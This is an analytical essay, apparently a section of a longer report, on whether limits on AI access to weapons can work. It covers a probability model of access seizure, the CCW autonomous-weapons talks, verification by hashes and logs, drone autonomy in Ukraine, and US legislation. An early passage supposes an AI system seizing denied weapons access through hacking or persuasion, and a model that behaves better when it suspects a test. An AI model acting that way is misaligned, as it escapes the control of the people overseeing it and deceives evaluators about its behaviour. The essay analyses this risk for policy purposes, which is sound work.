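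A white paper from the University of Surrey warns that Britain increasingly needs advanced AI to defend its critical infrastructure, and that the US government has shown it can order American models out of service. That power belongs to a foreign government rather than an AI system, but a country that depends this heavily on a model would also find it hard to switch the model off.

Gradual disempowerment is consistent with the first premise, because AI gets only what people give it. It challenges the second premise, that people will withhold what is dangerous, because no single step looks dangerous enough to refuse.

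### How much access limits achieve when a system can seize access

A simple formula shows how the value of access limits depends on the system they restrain. Let *a* be the chance that people grant an AI system access to something dangerous, such as a missile battery. Let *s* be the chance that the system seizes the access if they don't, by hacking or by persuading someone. The total chance that it gets access is then

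*a* + (1 − *a*) × *s*.

Suppose a law reduces *a* from 0.5 to 0.05. The table shows what this achieves for three invented values of *s*.

| Chance of seizing denied access (*s*) | Total before the law | Total after the law | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 6.0% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 55.0% | 14.5% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 75.0% | 52.5% | 30% |

The same law works very well against an AI system that can rarely break in, but much less well against one that succeeds half the time, because even a perfect ban, with *a* at zero, leaves a total of *s*. Access limits therefore lose value as AI systems become more capable, unless security also improves.

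Better security also helps more when the limits are strict. If *a* is 0.5, reducing *s* from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the total by only 27%, because half the time the system gets access without breaking in. If *a* is 0.05, the same improvement lowers the total by 72%, so an army that spends everything on either limits or security wastes much of the money.

The formula treats *a* and *s* as separate, but some measures change both. An army that removes a cable denies access and also makes seizure harder, while one that only changes a permission setting leaves the cable in place. The formula also covers only one target. If 100 separate weapon systems each had a 1% chance of being seized, and the chances were independent, the chance of losing at least one would be about 63%. The formula does not apply to dangerous knowledge, because the AI system needs no access to anything.

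Nobody has measured *s* for a real weapon, but there is reason to expect it to rise where defences don't improve. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks leading models could complete reliably had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Defenders can use AI too, but in an assessment the NCSC expects a large proportion of systems to become more vulnerable while others keep pace with the threat. An isolated nuclear launcher could stay near the top row of the table for a long time, while a cheap drone with old software might already be moving down it.

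Alignment affects *s* too, since a system has to attempt a seizure before it can succeed. If it would succeed in half its attempts but has only a 2% chance of trying, *s* is 0.01, and the law again removes 88% of the risk. But an army would find it hard to confirm the 2% figure if the model behaves better whenever it suspects a test. The figure would also apply only to the army's own model, and an enemy's model might be under orders to attempt a seizure.

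## Whether limits on military AI can be agreed, checked and kept

The second premise of the case for access limits is that people can and will withhold dangerous means from AI systems. For weapons, rival states would have to agree on what to withhold, check each other's compliance, and keep complying even in a war they might be losing.

### What states agreed in Geneva

The CCW's 128 members reached a compromise on 21 November 2026, NPR reports. Their expert group now has two years to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group will also recommend what legal force the instrument should have, according to A News, so the result could be a binding protocol or voluntary guidelines. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". The members settled for "elaborate",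 as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). That wording does not commit them to a treaty.

The expert group agreed a set of elements by consensus on 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. They include the working description of autonomous weapons, based on what a system can do. The group also confirmed that humanitarian law applies, and called for control and human judgement so that attacks comply with it. Other elements cover accountability and ways to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, on the principle that people must be able to understand how it will behave in different circumstances.

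The elements aren't binding, and many states think they leave out too much. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the September preparatory meeting, records Brazil's complaint that the final text had lost its references to reliability, predictability and traceability. Traceability, the ability to reconstruct afterwards how an attack came about, would have helped with checking. Brazil also regretted the loss of a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Austria blamed a few delegations for demanding fundamental changes at the last minute.

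France and the United States both noted that the group had not agreed on when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. The Pentagon's directive is also vague on this.

Most countries want negotiations on autonomous weapons. On 29 October, a UN General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a resolution calling for negotiations. The opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to The Straits Times' *UN to debate rules for 'killer robots'*. The vote was almost the same in 2023, when the committee approved its first resolution on these weapons by 164 to 5, but the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* does not list the United States among that year's opponents or abstainers. The United States may not have changed its position, because the 2023 resolution mainly requested a report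 on states' views, which is much easier to support than negotiations.

A government also gives up little by voting in New York. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 states that had said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' text. Of these, 66 belonged to the CCW, only about half of its members.

### Where the main states stand

In October the United States proposed spending five years on a non-binding instrument. At the preparatory meeting, its diplomats praised the agreed description of the weapons and asked for more sessions, specialist subgroups, and voluntary exchanges about how each army applies the law.

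Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions and thinks each state should choose its own form of human control. It also delayed the November conference on the opening day by demanding that observers speak only at the end. No other state supported the demand, International Business Times UK reports, but the conference works by consensus, so the other states couldn't outvote Russia.

China abstained in October. In Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde explains that China says it would favour a binding instrument once conditions are ripe. This position lets China avoid opposing a popular treaty without having to accept one soon. In a 2018 paper, China also defined the weapons very narrowly. To qualify, a weapon must, among other conditions, be impossible to stop after launch. A treaty using that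 definition would leave out most autonomous weapons that armies want.

Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or would have accepted one, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, which cites *The Guardian*. Yet Ukraine's own industry is trying to build autonomous drone swarms. A country can pursue such weapons and still want limits on them if it expects to be safer when its enemy has to stop too, but that depends on being able to tell whether the enemy has stopped.

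Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations at once. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) explains that campaigners wanted the negotiations to take one year. Any member of the CCW can block a decision, so supporters of a treaty could negotiate elsewhere. Human Rights Watch recommended this in 2022, pointing out that states had negotiated the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions outside the UN.

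Singapore raised the main objection in September, arguing that a binding treaty would hardly be effective without the states that have the most capable weapons. South Africa wants negotiations, but it also warned against moving them to another forum. A treaty among willing states could still discourage exports and give campaigners a standard to cite, but it would mostly bind countries that aren't leading the competition.

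Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute criticises a "ban or bust" mentality in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*. States may be able to combine binding rules with political commitments, an approach Switzerland is open to. Such a package might contain a short list of binding prohibitions and a longer set of technical standards that experts could update. That would partly answer the American objection that treaties change too slowly, but not the Russian objection to new restrictions of any kind.

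### Why autonomy is hard to check

A drone might have a camera, a small computer, a radio and a warhead. Its software finds a vehicle, sends a picture to an operator and waits for approval before attacking. An engineer could make the drone autonomous just by removing the instruction to wait. An army could send this update to a thousand drones overnight and reverse it before an inspector arrived, without changing how the drones look.

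Limits on military AI are harder to check than limits on nuclear weapons. American and Russian inspectors could count missiles at each other's bases, while satellites monitored silos and submarine ports. Satellite images can't show whether a drone's software waits for human approval before attacking.

Physical evidence can sometimes show that a weapon was autonomous. In July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three Ukrainian civilians. Ukrainian investigators and experts who examined the wreckage found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer well suited to recognising objects, but no components for remote piloting, according to a *New York Times* investigation summarised in Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026). People had reportedly programmed the drone to fly to the area, where its software selected the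 target.

A drone that can't receive messages can't have waited for approval to attack. A missile flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need a radio either, but it has less use for a computer that recognises objects. Wreckage with such a computer and no radio is therefore fairly strong evidence that the weapon chose its target without human approval. Finding a radio would prove only that someone could have approved the attack.

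This uncertainty makes it hard even to establish which weapons are already in use. In the same week of November, the news agency AFP wrote that Russia had reportedly used fully autonomous drones, while the news agency DPA reported that experts saw no evidence of such weapons in use.

The experts' definition depends on what a weapon can do, so an inspector wouldn't have to prove that an army had used the autonomous mode. But it is unclear whether "capable" includes what a drone could do after a software update. If it does, the definition could cover a large share of modern drones, including many that armies fly only by hand. If "capable" refers only to the installed software, an army can comply by uninstalling a program, even if it keeps a copy.

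Rules about destroying weapons have the same problem. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) would let states keep a few unlawful autonomous weapons for training and for developing countermeasures, but would require them to destroy the weapons afterwards. Inspectors could not confirm this by watching, as they can when soldiers blow up landmines, because an army could keep copies of the software.

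### Logs, test records and limits on hardware

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check human control of weapons without making armies reveal their secrets immediately. An army would record the evidence for each attack and the operator's decision. It would then calculate a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the record, and give only the hash to an international organisation. If inspectors later asked about the attack, the army would show them the record, and they could check that it matched the hash.

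Inspectors could check a random sample of records instead of every one. If 1% of attacks had no human approval, inspectors who examined 300 records would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one violation.

That calculation assumes that the records are complete and true. A hash shows only that nobody has altered a record since the army sealed it. Software could generate a false approval at the moment of attack, or the army could leave some attacks out of the records. Inspectors would therefore need an independent list of attacks, from videos or wreckage, to compare with the records. Some records could also be lost, because many drones destroy themselves when they attack and a jammed drone can't send its record first. Even a true record that an officer pressed a button wouldn't show whether the officer had time to understand the target.

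Armies at war are also unlikely to show their logs to an enemy's inspectors. Logs would probably be more useful to a country's own courts, auditors and legislature.

Test records have a similar limitation, because they describe only one version of the software. An army could calculate a hash of the version it tested (a short code derived from the software), and investigators could compare it with the hash of the software in a captured drone. If the two differed, the army would have to explain which version it had used and whether anyone had tested it.

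Some states already resist disclosure. As the expert group was finishing its work, Turkey said it understood the report to require no sharing of source code or training data, according to a UN transcript. A hash reveals neither, so this reservation needn't rule out using hashes. The pace of war is a larger difficulty, because if engineers release a new version every week to counter the enemy's jamming, the army will have to either keep the tests short or use untested software.

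Limits on hardware would avoid some of these problems, because an inspector can see a chip. But companies use computers like the Jetson Orin in robots, farm machines and cameras, so a limit strict enough to stop drone makers would also affect many civilian products. The United States has restricted exports of advanced electronics to Russia since 2022, but the Zaporizhzhia drone reportedly still contained an American chip.

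A narrower measure would limit how the warhead arms itself. Engineers could add a separate circuit that arms it only after receiving a coded signal from an operator, and give the drone's main computer no way to send that signal. American nuclear weapons have had coded locks since the 1960s. Inspectors could open a sample of drones and check the circuit. However, a technician in a workshop could bypass it with some wire, and an army would have good reason to do so if the enemy was jamming its signals.

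This lock makes more sense for large combat aircraft and warships than for small drones, because there are fewer large aircraft and warships, they take longer to modify, and other countries can count them. A treaty could start with these, although it would leave out the cheap drones that cause many of the deaths in Ukraine.

Rules about use may be easier to check than rules about possession. If a treaty banned autonomous attacks on people, investigators who recovered a drone with no radio and a human target profile would have strong evidence of a violation, even if they knew nothing about the army's other drones. The Help Net Security article recommends that international agreements authorize such investigations. The investigations would come too late for the victims, but would make violations riskier.

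### What happened to blinding lasers and landmines

A limit doesn't always need good inspections. In simple terms, an army has a selfish reason to comply if *q* × *c* is greater than *g*, where *q* is the chance that others would find out it had cheated, *c* is what it would lose if caught, and *g* is what it would gain by cheating. Being caught might lead to sanctions, the loss of allies, or an enemy that starts cheating too. If the army would gain little by cheating, even a low chance of detection can be enough to give it a reason to comply.

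The ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted in 1995, fits this description. It has no inspection system, but no army is known to have used such weapons on a large scale since then. Armies gave up little, because they had many other ways to stop a soldier. They also kept lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs, since the ban covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness.

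The expert group rejected a test based on design purpose for autonomous weapons, because a manufacturer could claim that it designed a drone for remote control and that autonomy was an extra. The group's test, based on what a weapon can do, closes this loophole. But it also covers more of the weapons armies already own, which makes a binding agreement harder to reach.

Anti-personnel mines were already in use around the world when states agreed to ban them in 1997. More than 160 countries joined the treaty. They report on their stockpiles each year and have destroyed over 55 million mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the United States almost entirely stopped using the mines for three decades, which suggests that a treaty can influence countries outside it.

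Russia's invasion of Ukraine then made mines more valuable to Russia's neighbours. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland openly gave the six months' notice required to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Ukraine couldn't leave this way, because a country at war remains bound until the war ends. Instead, it announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, a step the treaty doesn't provide for. The United States had approved sending Ukraine anti-personnel mines the year before.

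| | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel mines | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use when states made the rule | Very little | Widespread | No treaty yet, but use is growing |
| Military value | Low | Moderate, and high for a country that fears invasion | High where jamming is heavy |
| What others can check | Very little | Stockpiles and minefields | Some hardware, but hardly any software |
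| Has the limit held? | Yes | Mostly, until neighbours of Russia began leaving | Not applicable |

A full ban on autonomous weapons would be difficult because, like mines, they are useful to countries that fear a stronger neighbour and, like lasers, they are hard to check. A ban only on those that hunt people in towns looks more promising. These are probably worth much less to an army than ones that attack radars or missiles, so states would have less reason to cheat.

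Aguirre prefers the ban on biological weapons as a precedent. The United States gave up these weapons in 1969 without waiting for other countries, and states signed a treaty banning them three years later. But the treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it, then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for almost two decades. A country could hide software that removes human approval much more easily than it could hide factories and laboratories.

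### Jamming, numbers and speed in Ukraine

Many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine have AI that takes control for the last 500 metres of an attack, Mother Jones reports. Jamming, hills or buildings often break the radio link over that distance. Typically, the operator chooses a target on the screen and the software keeps the drone pointed at it, so a person is still in the loop.

At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone covers those 500 metres in 18 seconds, during which nobody may be able to call it off. If better jammers break the link 5 kilometres away, the drone flies without contact for three minutes. At 20 kilometres, it flies without contact for 12 minutes, and the operator may never have seen a target, in which case the software must find one. An army could reach this point through a series of small improvements without deciding to let machines choose whom to kill.

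Armies can also get around jamming without giving up control. Both sides fly drones that unwind a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands that a radio jammer can't block. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag, so it doesn't suit every attack. But some of the pressure for autonomy comes from jamming, and cables can relieve that pressure where they are practical.

The shortage of people is harder to avoid. A pilot usually flies one drone at a time, while Ukraine reported producing more than 2 million drones in 2024, or about 5,500 a day. Blanchard points out that autonomous weapons can compensate for a shortage of frontline soldiers, and that losing the weapons matters less if they are cheap. A country with a smaller population than its enemy therefore has a strong reason to let one person launch many drones.

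Speed matters most in defence. If 50 attack drones are 2 kilometres away and fly at 150 kilometres an hour, a crew has 48 seconds before they arrive, or about one second per drone. An automatic gun or interceptor is the obvious answer, and the ICRC's limits would allow one. The need for speed is therefore a good reason to exempt this kind of defence from a ban, but a weak reason to exempt drones that search a town for hours.

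### Why AI may spread faster in armies than in companies

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI cautiously, but leave armies out of their argument. Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, argues in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Lawfare, 2026) that the forces that slow adoption in business are weaker in armies, and sometimes speed it up.

Competition is one reason armies adopt AI without waiting for better evidence about it. An army that waits may lose a war, whereas a hospital may lose little by waiting for better evidence about a diagnostic tool. Commanders plan for what the enemy might have, so uncertainty about AI gives them a reason to adopt it sooner. Armies also have special procedures for buying equipment quickly or in secret.

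Another reason is that much of the harm from mistakes falls on other people. A company can be sued if its hiring software discriminates, whereas taxpayers pay for a failed weapon and civilians may die from a faulty one. Sullivan's example is Ukraine's "Test in Ukraine" programme, which lets foreign companies try their weapons in combat. The head of the government-backed organisation that runs it advertises that companies don't have to wait months for testing permits. Manufacturers get rapid feedback while Ukrainian soldiers and civilians take the risk.

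Even accurate software can increase the harm to civilians. Sullivan writes that AI helped the Israeli army go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day, a pace of 36,500 a year. The law requires armies to weigh expected civilian harm separately for each strike. Suppose, using an invented death rate, that every strike is lawful and one civilian dies for every two strikes. An army that went from 50 strikes a year to 36,500 would go from killing 25 civilians a year to killing 18,250. A limit on the harm from each strike can therefore fail to limit the total.

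Sullivan's third reason is secrecy. A judge will notice if a chatbot invents a legal case, but outsiders seldom learn whether a targeting system chose the right house, and sometimes the army doesn't know either. Military researchers found that misidentification caused about half of the incidents that harmed civilians between 2007 and 2012.

Sullivan overstates the contrast somewhat. Bad weapons also kill an army's own people, as happened in the Patriot shootdowns, so officers have reason to distrust equipment that might do so. Large armies can also be slow to change. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon ordered a review of funding for exercises and experiments that don't make meaningful use of AI. This threat to funding suggests that not every unit was rushing to adopt AI.

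But the threat itself supports Sullivan's argument. A business can usually choose when to adopt AI, but the Pentagon's leaders told units that they could lose funding if they moved slowly. In its strategy, the Pentagon describes AI as a race in which "speed wins" and accepts "imperfect alignment" as a smaller danger than moving too slowly. Its officials also put some of the details in classified annexes, which makes it harder for outsiders to know what risks they will accept.

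This attitude is a problem for people who want to limit AI's access to weapons instead of aligning it. Their approach only works if armies keep a system away from weapons when it might have the wrong aims, even if it would be useful.

Withdrawing access is difficult too. On 27 February 2026 the US government turned against Anthropic over its restrictions on Claude. Sullivan notes that American forces reportedly used Claude when they began operations against Iran less than 24 hours later. This broke no rule, because the Pentagon had given itself six months to phase the model out. But it shows how hard it can be for an army to stop using a system while it prepares for war, even when its leaders have publicly called the supplier a risk.

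The Pentagon is setting up a permanent Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone programmes. DefenseScoop reports that an internal memo of 30 November 2026 sets deadlines for the command, which would begin operating by 1 October 2027. The command would probably resist later limits, because it would have its own budget and officers whose careers depend on autonomous weapons. But it could also make limits easier to apply, because one headquarters could keep the test records and control the software updates for weapons that now belong to many units.

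### American bills and defence acts

A national law avoids some of the problems of a treaty. Congress can withhold money, demand secret documents, question officers and send auditors, who could in principle read software that international inspectors will never see. Russia and China would not give foreign inspectors any of these powers.

As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires a person to approve an attack by an autonomous weapon. The main rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which the executive branch can rewrite without congressional approval.

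The most direct attempt to change this is the AI Guardrails Act, which Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced in March 2026. It would prohibit the Defense Department from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and using AI to launch nuclear weapons. The first two prohibitions resemble the restrictions Anthropic had refused to drop, but as law they would apply no matter which company supplied the model.

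Congress hasn't passed the bill. The provisions it has enacted in annual defence authorisation acts mostly require the Pentagon to report what it does.

| Measure | Status | What it binds the Pentagon to do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act | Bill | Would forbid killing with autonomous weapons without human authorisation |
| Defence act for 2024, section 251 | Law | Tell Congress within 30 days about changes to Directive 3000.09 |
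| Defence act for 2025, section 1066 | Law | Report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys |
| Defence act for 2026, waiver notice | Law | Tell Congress when it waives the directive's senior review |

The Pentagon could obey all three laws and still deploy a weapon that searches for people by itself, as long as it reported the weapon. Reporting has some value, because Congress can't restrict weapons it doesn't know about. But the reports go to congressional committees and may be classified, so they do little to reassure other countries.

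The effect of Slotkin's bill would depend on what counts as authorisation. If an officer had to approve each attack, American forces would have to give up weapons like the Harpy, and a ship's crew would need an exception before switching its missile-defence gun to automatic. If activating the weapon counted as authorisation, the bill would add little to the existing directive. A compromise would require approval of each attack on people but let crews authorise a defensive gun for a limited time and area.

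Such a law would restrain only the United States, and opponents can object to that, but the same was true of the American decision to give up biological weapons in 1969. Other governments could hardly expect a treaty to restrain the American military if Congress had not been willing to do so. The bill would also leave gaps at home, since it applies to the Defense Department and the CIA has also carried out drone strikes. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in January 2027, it will lapse and Slotkin will have to reintroduce it.
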